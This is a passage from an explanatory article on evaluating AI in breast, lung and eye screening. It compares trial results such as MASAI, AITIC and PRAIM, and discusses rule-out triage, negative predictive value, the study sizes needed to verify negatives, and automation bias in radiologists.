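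The margin permits about 35 additional interval cancers per 100,000 women. ScreenTrustCAD's margin allowed 67 missed cancers and the NHS margin allowed 79. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the first, because some missed cancers are found only at the next screen.

The margin is also looser than it looks, because many interval cancers have nothing to do with how well people read the images. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers and found visible signs of cancer in 31%. Lång and colleagues cite estimates that 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs. If only a fifth to a third of interval cancers are avoidable misses, a 20% rise in the total would mean that avoidable misses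 had risen by at least 60% and perhaps doubled.

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but this doesn't prove that the AI pathway was better. If the two pathways were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about four out of ten such trials (p = 0.41). The confidence interval includes both a reduction of a third and an increase of nearly a fifth. A trial with a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12% would need more than a million women.

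*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly calls the reduction in interval cancer nonsignificant, but much of the coverage missed this. ecancer's article states that AI-supported mammography reduces later diagnoses by 12%, and Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, writes of significant decreases in interval cancer. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), fewer large ones (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but each is small enough to be due to chance, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

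### What caused the gain?

Because MASAI was randomised, it could count the interval cancers that occurred under the AI pathway alone, which a paired study like ScreenTrustCAD can't do. That count also includes the effect of changes in the readers' behaviour. If radiologists searched less carefully when they saw a low score, the cancers they missed as a result are among the 82 interval cancers.

But MASAI tested several changes together. The AI group had fewer readers than the control group, and those readers saw AI scores and marks and were told to recall the highest-scoring women. The scores, marks and instruction presumably produced the gain, and they may also have made up for some loss from single reading. A service that adopted the triage without the marks couldn't rely on MASAI's result. Giving every image two readers and AI marks might find even more cancers, but it wouldn't save any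 readings. Separating the effects would take a four-group trial of triage alone, marks alone, both, and neither.

Existing data can answer part of the question. Lång's team is now running the same AI on the control group's images to compare women with similar scores, according to Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. Among women scoring 1 to 7, the AI group had one reader and no marks, while the control group had two readers. If the AI group has more interval cancers at these scores, the likely cause is single reading or the reader's knowledge that the score was low. Among women scoring 10, both groups had two readers, so any difference should come from the scores, the marks and the recall instruction.

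This comparison would also test directly whether more cancers are missed in the images that fewer people read. The total of 82 can't show that, because fewer misses among high-scoring women could offset more misses among low-scoring ones. That might be acceptable for the programme as a whole, but the women who lost a reader would be worse off.

### Overdiagnosis

Finding more cancers at screening is a benefit only if some of them would have done harm. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers. Yet by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group. The AI group had 76 more cancers diagnosed at screening, but only 11 fewer diagnosed afterwards. The remaining 65 must be some mix of cancers that would have appeared later, cancers that would never have caused trouble,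 and a chance difference between the groups.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't prove that women benefited, because the calculation counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes. Suppose that all 76 additional cancers were harmless and that the AI group had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group. Its sensitivity would be 338 out of 431, or 78.4%, compared with 73.8% in the control group, even though no woman had benefited. The interval cancer rate per 1,000 women is a better main outcome because detecting harmless cancers can't lower it.

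Pre-invasive cancers show the same weakness in the opposite direction. Radiologists found 51% more of them with AI (68 against 45), yet Allegretto reports a sensitivity for these cancers of 90.7% with AI and 91.8% without. Pre-invasive cancers rarely surface between screens, so this sensitivity is always high and is almost useless for judging how many a programme finds.

The kinds of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Pre-invasive cancers made up 22 of the 41 additional cancers in the first report, but only 23 of 76 in the second. According to Lund University, a large share of the additional pre-invasive cancers were of the more severe type. Lång and colleagues contrast their results with a study by Fenton's team of older computer-aided detection, in which detection of pre-invasive cancers rose by 34% with no matching rise in invasive ones. MASAI's gain was mostly in invasive cancers,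 although some of those grow slowly too.

The next screening round should be more informative. Lång and colleagues explain that a more sensitive method finds a backlog of cancers when a programme first uses it, and detection should then level off. If AI merely found cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find than the control group in the next round, as long as readers treat both groups alike. If the additional cancers were overdiagnosed, the AI group's surplus will remain. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study that round.

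Evidence of a reduction in deaths is further off. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* notes that no study has directly shown that AI in screening improves survival. In Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'*, Lång calls the interval cancer rate "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". That may be right, but MASAI has not yet shown a reduction in that rate. Lång and colleagues themselves cite three-dimensional mammography as a precedent for caution, since it also finds more cancers but researchers haven't convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers.

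### Other criticisms of MASAI

Three American breast radiologists told Hall their reservations about the trial. Stamatia Destounis pointed out that it covered only 20 months and had no long-term data. Wendie Berg noted that it evaluated a single screening round, and Amy Patel questioned whether the results apply in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez added in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial tested one AI system with one type of X-ray machine, didn't assess cost-effectiveness, and lacked data on race or ethnicity.

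Lång and colleagues concede most of this. All the reading took place at one unit in Malmö, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. The researchers expect differences between radiologists to matter more than differences between AI systems or machines. If so, the experience of the remaining reader is the biggest obstacle to reproducing the result elsewhere. The team is also working on cost-effectiveness.

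Software updates are harder to deal with. The researchers are storing the trial's mammograms so they can rescore them with newer versions. This will show whether a new version gives the same cancers high scores, but not how radiologists would have responded to its marks.

Several Swedish regions introduced AI support before the interval cancer results existed. In Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lång describes adoption as "a rather low bar", since a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing systems. But she told ecancer that services should introduce AI cautiously and monitor its effects continuously.

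### Routine use in Copenhagen

The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, introduced allocation triage on 18 November 2021, well before MASAI had reported any results. Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared the women screened in the following 11 months with those screened in the year before in *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*. One senior radiologist read each examination that Transpara scored up to 5, or up to 7 from May 2022, and two radiologists read each of the rest with AI support. About two-thirds of the women had one reader under these rules. The region was more cautious than MASAI, which used a single reader for all scores up to 9.

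| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Recall rate | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Women recalled without cancer | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Invasive share of cancers found | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median time since previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

These figures look better than MASAI's, since detection rose while recalls fell by a fifth. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. The women in the AI period had waited almost five months longer since their previous screen, which gave cancers more time to grow and become visible. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), a talk by the head of the region's programme, compares women with similar gaps. Among those who had waited 2.33 to 2.66 years, detection rose from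 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, so the longer wait is probably not the whole explanation. However, only about a quarter of the women in the AI period had waited that short a time, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

The fall in recalls may simply be a return to normal. Vejborg's slides give a recall rate of 2.5% for the 2018 to 2020 screening round, close to the 2.46% with AI. The rate of 3.09% just before AI was unusually high. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* suggests that recall rates differ between AI programmes because of their thresholds and arbitration rules, but in Copenhagen the choice of baseline year may matter just as much.

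The Danish data also raise the question of overdiagnosis. Based on the published counts, pre-invasive cancers rose about 60%, from 1.1 to 1.7 per 1,000, and invasive cancers rose about 11%, from 5.9 to 6.6.

Up to the end of 2022, the single readers found 14 cancers among 53,438 low-scoring examinations. According to Vejborg, all 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram, which the radiologist could see and the AI couldn't. These figures don't show how many more cancers a second reader would have found, and Vejborg names interval cancers as the next thing to study.

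A later before-and-after study of 270,974 women by Lauritzen and others does report interval cancers. They made up 26.7% of all cancers with AI, compared with 30.3% before, which the researchers present as an important improvement. But detection also rose, from 6.5 to 7.8 per 1,000. If these figures cover the same women, the interval cancer rate was about 2.8 per 1,000 in both periods, and the share fell only because the programme found more cancers at screening. It would have fallen just as much if the additional cancers were harmless. The result suggests that AI support didn't increase interval cancers, which is the most important thing to show for allocation triage, but it isn't evidence that AI reduced them.

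### When AI only reorders the queue

Another kind of triage changes when people read an image but not how many people read it. The AI moves suspicious images to the front of the queue. A patient whom the AI wrongly rates as normal still gets a human reading, but may wait longer for it. An evaluation must prove that patients with the disease get a diagnosis sooner, without harmful delays for those at the back of the queue.

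LungIMPACT tested this on chest X-rays that family doctors and other primary care staff had requested at five English NHS trusts (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*). These patients weren't taking part in a screening programme, and a suspicious X-ray usually leads to a CT scan. On randomly chosen days, an AI called qXR alerted staff to abnormal X-rays so that they could report them first, and on the other days it sent no alerts. Reporters could see the AI's findings every day, so LungIMPACT, unlike MASAI, isolated the effect of one function, the alerts.

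The researchers analysed 93,326 X-rays taken between July 2023 and December 2024, and 558 patients turned out to have lung cancer.

| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without prioritisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

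Only the time to the report changed significantly. The 13 hours saved were about 1% of the 46-day wait, although the saving was probably larger for the X-rays that the AI flagged. Cancer stage at diagnosis didn't differ either. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, the principal investigator, said in an announcement by UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial. Patients still had to wait for a CT appointment, a clinic slot and a team meeting. NHS guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 scans in the whole trial were done that quickly.

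The trial rules out a large benefit more firmly than a small one. The confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a reduction of ten days. The 53-day median for CT scans is misleading because it includes many scans unrelated to the X-ray. Among scans within 14 days, the median was eight days in both groups, but that analysis can't detect whether prioritisation brought more patients inside the 14 days. It may have, since the published counts show that 3.4% of patients had a scan within 14 days with prioritisation and 3.0% without. However, this wasn't one of the trial's outcomes, and the mix of hospitals differed slightly between the groups, so the difference may not be due to prioritisation.

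There was little sign that prioritisation harmed patients at the back of the queue. The slowest quarter of reports took no longer than before, although a breakdown by AI result would be a better test. The AI had rated the X-ray as normal for 55 of the 558 patients with cancer, and these are the patients prioritisation could delay.

An earlier trial shows that faster reporting can help when the rest of the pathway keeps up. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022), radiographers working without AI reported X-rays immediately and could send patients straight to a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, though the trial included only 49 cancers. Woznitza and colleagues advise against adding AI prioritisation to the existing NHS pathway. They suggest that an AI flag should instead prompt an immediate human review and, if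 the reviewer agrees, a prearranged set of further tests.

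## What must be shown when no person looks?

In rule-out triage, no person sees the images with the lowest scores, so the evaluation must show that those images contain almost no cancers that people would have found. A system that is the sole reader decides which women to recall as well, so its evaluation must also show that its flags are reliable enough to act on without human review.

Rule-out triage and sole reading need different thresholds. In the Malmö simulation with three-dimensional mammograms, Transpara ruled out only examinations with scores up to 3, according to the details Sossavi and colleagues collected. As sole reader, it classified everything below 7.57 as normal. An examination with a score of 5 would go to two radiologists under triage but get a normal result under sole reading. Rule-out triage has stronger support than sole reading. The evidence for sole reading in breast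 screening is thin, since even ScreenTrustCAD's "AI alone" pathway had two radiologists review each examination the AI flagged.

### AITIC

*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2026) reports AITIC, a trial of rule-out triage on live cases in Córdoba, Spain, from March 2022 to January 2024. The trial had a paired design, so the examinations of all 31,301 women went through two strategies. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI strategy, Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. Examinations scoring 1 to 7 counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The counts in the table come from OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*.

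| Measure | Double reading | AI strategy | Relative change (95% confidence interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human readings | 62,602 | 22,768 | −63.6% |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 | +15.2% (6.6% to 24.4%) |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 | |
| Recall rate | 4.8% | 5.5% | +14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%) |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% | |

The AI strategy was superior on cancer detection but failed to show noninferiority on recall rate. The trial allowed a relative increase of 5%, and the whole confidence interval lies above that limit, so recalls rose by more than the researchers had agreed to accept. Allegretto wrongly reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the recall rate achieved noninferiority. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* wrongly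 calls the results consistent across both types of mammogram. With ordinary two-dimensional mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and recalled another 1.3% of the women. With three-dimensional mammograms (tomosynthesis), neither rate changed much.

A service might still accept the extra recalls. The published percentages imply about 220 more recalls for 30 more cancers found. That is roughly six false alarms per additional cancer, about the same as in Córdoba's ordinary double reading. Overdiagnosis is again a concern, because the AI strategy found 35% more pre-invasive cancers but only 10% more invasive ones.

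### Where the gain came from

Both strategies found 174 of the cancers. The AI strategy alone found another 54, and double reading alone found 24. All 54 must have had scores of 8 to 10, because the AI strategy couldn't recall anyone with a lower score. Of the 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed, 11 had scores of 1 to 7. Ruling out images therefore lost 11 cancers and produced no extra detections. The extra detections came from the AI support that radiologists had while reading the remaining images.

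If Córdoba had ruled out the same images but left radiologists to read the rest without AI, it would have found 187 cancers instead of 198, a loss of 5.6%, slightly more than the 5% the trial allowed. AITIC therefore supports combining ruling out with AI-supported reading. A service that used AI only to rule out images would probably find fewer cancers than before.

Nine of the 11 lost cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although these made up less than half of the examinations ruled out. That is about 10 per 10,000 ruled-out tomosynthesis examinations, compared with about 2 per 10,000 ruled-out ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but chance would rarely produce such a large gap.

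A Norwegian simulation gave a more favourable result for tomosynthesis. Yao and Chae report that Moshina and colleagues ran a commercial AI on 30,724 stored examinations and calculated that ruling out the low-risk ones would reduce human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. If the programme found between 5 and 10 cancers per 1,000 women, 2.7% is only four to eight cancers, so the estimate is imprecise. Giving the AI each woman's earlier images didn't significantly improve its accuracy. A service that uses tomosynthesis should check its own system and threshold before relying on either study.

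### What double reading protected in AITIC

The women in AITIC took little risk, because two radiologists also read every image in the usual way and recalled the 11 women with cancer whom the AI had cleared. As in other paired studies, nobody therefore knows how many of those cancers would have surfaced before the next screen, or how much harm the delay in diagnosis would have done.

In routine use, radiologists would have no such backup and would see only the more suspicious images, in which cancer was about three times as common as in the full set. They might read those images differently, as with GEMINI's simulated workflows.

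Nobody has yet tested how well the unit would notice faults either. A radiologist who opens a mammogram can see that it is blurred or that the breast is badly positioned, even if there is no sign of cancer. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted by Radiology Business, say that a service needs automated checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the AI before it stops reading low-risk images.

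### PRAIM without human reading

PRAIM, the German study of AI advice, has a much larger sample of images that an AI tagged as normal. Radiologists still read these 262,055 examinations and found 45 cancers, which is 1.7 per 10,000 tagged examinations and 1.6% of the 2,881 cancers found in the study.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if every tagged examination had received a normal result without a person reading it. The table compares the AI group with the control group, using the same statistical adjustment as the main analysis.

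| Measure | Change with AI, all images read | Change with AI, tagged images not read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found | +17.6% | +16.7% |
| Recalls | −2.5% | −15.0% |
| Consensus conferences | +1.4% | −19.4% |

Readings would fall by 56.7%. Recalls would fall so much because few recalls from the tagged images led to a cancer. Finding the 45 cancers took about 524,000 readings and 3,067 recalls, or 68 recalls per cancer, compared with about six for the other examinations.

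As in AITIC, the 16.7% gain came from AI support on images that weren't ruled out, in this case probably from the alerts. Ruling out images could only reduce the gain, so the gain doesn't show that doing so is harmless. The estimate is also as uncertain as PRAIM's main result.

The 1.6% loss is probably an underestimate too, because the "normal" tag may have made radiologists in the AI group search less carefully. In the control group, the loss would have been 2.1% of the cancers found, even though the AI classed a smaller share of that group's examinations as normal.

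In MASAI, which used two-dimensional mammograms, single readers found 2.0 cancers per 10,000 women with scores of 1 to 7. The rates were similar in PRAIM and for two-dimensional mammograms in AITIC, although the three studies used different kinds of human reading. A reasonable working estimate for these systems is about 2 cancers lost per 10,000 images ruled out.

### Why negative predictive value misleads

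The negative predictive value is as uninformative here as it was for double reading in Denmark. For PRAIM's "normal" tag it was 99.98%, counting only cancers found at screening, but calling every image normal would have given 99.4%, because there were 6.2 such cancers per 1,000 women.

The rate of missed cancers among ruled-out images equals the share of all cancers that the AI rules out, times the cancer rate, divided by the share of images it rules out. In the next table, the AI rules out 56.7% of images, as in PRAIM, and only the share of all cancers that it rules out varies.

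| Share of cancers ruled out | Cancers lost per million women screened | Negative predictive value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.6% (PRAIM) | 97 | 99.98% |
| 5% | 312 | 99.95% |
| 10% | 624 | 99.89% |
| 56.7% (images chosen at random) | 3,540 | 99.38% |

A company could truthfully advertise a negative predictive value of 99.9% for a system that misses one cancer in ten. This value also rises when the same system is used where cancer is rarer, although the system is no better at recognising it. The share of cancers missed and the number missed per million women are much more useful to a service deciding whether to stop reading the images the system marks as negative.

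### How many verified negatives are enough?

A verified negative is an image that the AI ruled out, with independent evidence that it was right. That evidence could come from two people reading the image without seeing the AI's result, or from the service following the woman until her next screen. The table uses the rule of three to give the number of verified negatives needed for each of three claims, and the chance that a system with PRAIM's rate of 1.7 per 10,000 would pass.

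| Claim: lost cancers are rarer than | Verified negatives needed, with no cancers | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1.7 per 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 3 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | Under 1% |

Such a system should fail the last test, because that claim is false for it. But it would usually fail the middle test too, even though that claim is true, because the test allows no missed cancers. A useful study must therefore be large enough to allow some misses. To have a four-in-five chance of showing that the rate is below 3 per 10,000, researchers would need about 100,000 verified negatives and could accept up to 20 cancers among them. At PRAIM's rule-out rate, that means screening about 176,000 women.

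PRAIM was large enough that its 45 cancers put the one-sided upper limit on the true rate at about 2.2 per 10,000, counting only cancers that its radiologists could find. By the same calculation, AITIC's 11 cancers among 19,917 ruled-out examinations are compatible with a true rate of up to 9 per 10,000.

Perfect results from small studies deserve caution. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation by Dembrower and others, with 547 cancer patients and 6,817 healthy women, which suggested that AI could clear many women without missing any cancer that radiologists would have detected. Even if radiologists had detected all 547 cancers, the true share missed by AI could have been as high as 0.5%, and the limit would be higher if they had detected fewer. In AITIC, which came later and used a different system and threshold, the share missed was 5.6%.

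Stored images are the easiest way to get enough cases. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence System for Breast Cancer Detection* (2024) used 661,695 Norwegian mammograms from women who had 3,807 screen-detected and 1,110 interval cancers among them. But even a study of this size can't show whether the software will keep working after an update or a change of X-ray machine. PRAIM's software was updated ten times during the study, including three updates to the AI models, so its figure of 45 cancers isn't a result for a single fixed system.

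### Checking results that nobody reads

Once a service stops reading low-scoring images, it loses the easiest way to find the AI's errors. When a missed cancer is eventually found, someone still has to judge whether it was visible on the original image.

The lost cancers are also hard to distinguish from interval cancers that would have occurred anyway. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 women with low scores have an interval cancer even when two people read their images, and that removing the readers adds 2 more. By the usual approximation, a randomised trial would need more than 400,000 women with low scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. It would need even more if some of the additional cancers were found only at the next screen.

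A service could instead have people read a random sample of the ruled-out images, which would catch a breakdown in the AI but is too weak a check to catch a gradual decline. If the service screened 100,000 women a year, ruled out 56.7% and checked a tenth of those, people would read about 5,700 images. At PRAIM's rate they would find one cancer a year. If the AI's error rate doubled they would find two, an increase nobody could distinguish from chance. If a fault made the AI clear images at random, the sample would contain about 35 cancers, so the problem would soon become obvious.

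### Eye screening in American clinics

AI already reads medical images on its own in some other fields. Diabetes can damage the retina at the back of the eye, and treatment works best if doctors find the damage early. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which checks images of the retina for this damage. It was the first AI in any field of medicine to give a diagnostic result without a clinician interpreting the image.

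Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR on 900 people with diabetes and no known eye disease. Ordinary staff at ten primary care sites took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took better images of the same eyes, covering more than twice as much of the retina. An independent reading centre judged the eyes from those images and from scans that show swelling.

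Among the 819 people with complete results, 198 had disease that needed further evaluation, and the AI detected 173 of them. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, against targets of 85% and 82.5%. The lower bound of the confidence interval for sensitivity was 81.8%, so the trial didn't prove that true sensitivity exceeds 85%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the stricter reference standard and to photographs taken by less experienced staff.

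The AI gave 581 people a negative result, and 25 of them (4.3%) had disease. The trial had enrolled extra high-risk participants, but this is still dozens of times the rate of radiologist-detected cancers among images ruled out in AITIC. The higher rate was more acceptable here because the AI detected all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and most of those it missed could expect another annual test. A positive result also led to an examination by an eye specialist, so nobody would start treatment based on the AI's result alone.

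Existing eye care also missed disease. Abràmoff and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining patients directly detected only 33% to 73% of the disease identified by the same grading standard. An imperfect test at the family doctor's office could therefore find disease in people who would otherwise have had no examination.

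Reading without a person can also benefit patients by giving them their results immediately, which a comparison of accuracy does not measure. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda that screened 827 people with diabetes. Of the 275 who needed a referral, some got the AI's result at once and others waited for human grading. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended the referral appointment, compared with 39.6% in the other group, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

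*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three prospective studies of a newer system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients and a panel of experts as the reference. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker.

Use has grown slowly. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that IDx-DR is in over 1,000 clinics, according to its maker, and that the maker accepts contractual liability for its results. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* reports that fewer than 5% of diabetic patients in an American analysis had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, although a billing code for it has existed since 2021.

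### Eye screening in Britain

The UK already has organised eye screening, so an AI has to compete with trained human graders. In England, a first grader examines every set of images. A second grader checks those that look abnormal or are unreadable, plus a random 10% of the normal ones. A 2024 proposal would replace the first grader with an AI for rule-out triage, using the kind of sampling described above. People would still examine every positive or unreadable case and a random 10% of the negatives, but nobody would see the other negatives.

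Scotland has used an automated first grader in diabetic eye screening since 2011, as the UK National Screening Committee (2021) notes. The committee, which advises ministers on screening, has been more cautious about England. Its external review, *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), found that some AI systems met the accuracy standard, but that the evidence on patient outcomes and cost-effectiveness was insufficient. Three systems matched human graders' sensitivity for disease that needs referral but had lower specificity, so they would send more healthy people's images to second graders.

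The three results came from a large English study by Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*. *First-of-Its-Kind Platform Evaluates AI Fairness and Accuracy in Diabetic Eye Disease Screening* (Ophthalmology Breaking News) reports accuracy of 95.8% to 99.5% for the most advanced disease and describes performance as consistent across ethnic groups. That claim of consistency is too general for a service choosing among products. *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (UK National Screening Committee, 2026) warns that some systems may perform differently depending on a patient's ethnicity or age.

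In May 2026 the committee still didn't recommend automated grading, but it opened a consultation, which ran until 3 August, on the review's suggestion that the NHS test the better systems in real services. The contrast with the United States is reasonable even though the technology is similar, because an American clinic may be choosing between AI and no examination, while an English service would be giving up a human check that already works. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports that less than two-thirds of American adults keep to recommended eye screening, which is higher than Abràmoff's estimate but still low. Existing care isn't the only factor in the choice, however. South-Eastern Norway's public health authority has chosen a system that needs no ophthalmologist's review, according to a company announcement in Insight's *World first health system to adopt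 autonomous AI eye screening*.

### Tuberculosis and normal chest X-rays

Many countries with high rates of tuberculosis have too few people to read chest X-rays. In 2021 the World Health Organization made a conditional recommendation, based on low-certainty evidence, that screening programmes may use software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. A patient whose tuberculosis is missed can die or infect others. But people also go untreated when no radiologist is available to read their X-rays. A positive X-ray normally leads to a laboratory test of sputum, so programmes can use a low threshold and accept many false alarms, as long as they can afford the tests.

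Autonomous reporting of normal chest X-rays is closer to rule-out triage in breast screening. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, which reports X-rays that it judges normal and leaves the others to radiologists. Its evaluation has to prove a broader claim than in eye or tuberculosis screening, because "normal" means free of any important abnormality, while those systems look for one disease. Even a system with a narrow task, such as IDx-DR, can miss other eye diseases. Abràmoff and colleagues counted six people with possible signs of glaucoma whom it didn't flag.

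In the LungIMPACT trial, an AI that only reordered the queue rated the X-rays of about one in ten patients with lung cancer as normal. Some of the cancers may not have been visible on the X-rays, and a system meant to clear patients would need a more cautious threshold. But doctors often request such X-rays because of symptoms, so a false "normal" could delay the search for a cause. Where human reporting is available, the case for removing it depends almost entirely on how few patients with serious disease the AI clears.

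### Should AI have to do better than people?

European breast screening programmes resemble English eye screening more than American clinics or tuberculosis programmes. They have a working human check, and a missed cancer can deprive a woman of her best chance of treatment. In rule-out triage, a positive result leads to human readers and then to the clinic, but this helps only the women whose images the AI doesn't clear.

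One argument for requiring software to perform better than humans is that its errors can be systematic. A faulty update can affect every hospital that installs it, whereas a tired radiologist may miss cancers for an afternoon. Because negative results take a long time to verify, a service could repeat the same error for years. A stricter standard at the start leaves room for some unnoticed deterioration.

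Automation may also be unfair to the women whose cancers it misses. In PRAIM, radiologists found cancer in 45 women whose images the AI had classified as normal. In an automated service, each of them could later learn that an ordinary reading would probably have caught her cancer. It would be little comfort to her that the programme found more cancers in other women, and it is unclear who should be liable.

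The argument against a higher standard is that human errors would escape the same scrutiny. Double reading in Denmark missed about a quarter of the cancers diagnosed within two years, and no programme stops screening because of it. Human reading of low-risk images also does harm. In PRAIM it led to about 3,000 false alarms, which put women through worry and further tests with no benefit.

Radiologists' time also matters. In PRAIM, one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with about one in 12,000 readings of images tagged as normal. A short-staffed service might save more women by having its radiologists read suspicious images, staff assessment clinics or reduce waiting lists instead. Where no human reader is available, requiring AI to be better than a human can leave people with no screening.

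For an established breast programme, the stronger case is for a strict limit on the cancers lost among ruled-out images, set separately from the programme's overall detection rate. The limit needn't be zero. PRAIM's figures suggest that ruling out images would lose about 100 cancers per million women screened, but avoid roughly 6,500 false alarms and more than a million readings. A programme can reasonably accept or reject that trade-off, but it should tell the women it invites about these numbers and be able to show that they still hold once radiologists no longer read the ruled-out images.

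## How does AI change the judgement of the people who remain?

In every role except sole reader, AI leaves some decisions to people, and seeing its output may change what they decide. Automation bias can lead a reader to accept a wrong flag and recall a healthy woman, or to pass over a cancer because the AI marked nothing. People can also make mistakes by ignoring correct AI output, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion.

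Average results can hide all of these errors. A reader using AI may find more cancers overall and still miss some that they would have found alone.

### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each one a BI-RADS category, a grade of how suspicious the image looks. Every image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

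| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI suggested the wrong category, even the very experienced radiologists chose the correct one less than half the time. The inexperienced ones were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Since every image came with a suggestion, the experiment can't show how many images the radiologists would have misjudged without one. But accuracy was 37 to 60 percentage points lower with wrong suggestions than with correct ones, which is hard to explain by difficult images alone. A wrong category doesn't always mean a wrong decision about recall.

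These figures don't predict how often radiologists will go wrong in practice, because 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. A screening AI is rarely wrong when it classes an image as normal. In PRAIM, radiologists found a cancer in only one of about 5,800 examinations tagged as normal. Harm depends on how often the AI is wrong as well as how often people follow it, so the total should be much smaller than in the experiment. However, frequent mistakes give radiologists a chance to become wary. Those who see one wrong tag a year don't get that chance, so they could be more inclined to follow the AI than radiologists in the laboratory.

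An AI's flags are wrong far more often than its "normal" results. In GEMINI, fewer than one in 100 of the AI's additional flags led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists may therefore learn from daily work to trust an AI when it marks nothing and to doubt it when it raises a flag. Both habits are sensible on average, but they can lead a radiologist to overlook a cancer that the AI missed or dismiss one that it found.

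### False marks and missing marks

Experience seems to protect people better against an AI's false marks than against its missing ones. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (weak, bulging spots in arteries) on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without. With the AI, they had to look at its marks before the scan itself. The AI had put at least one false mark on half the scans.

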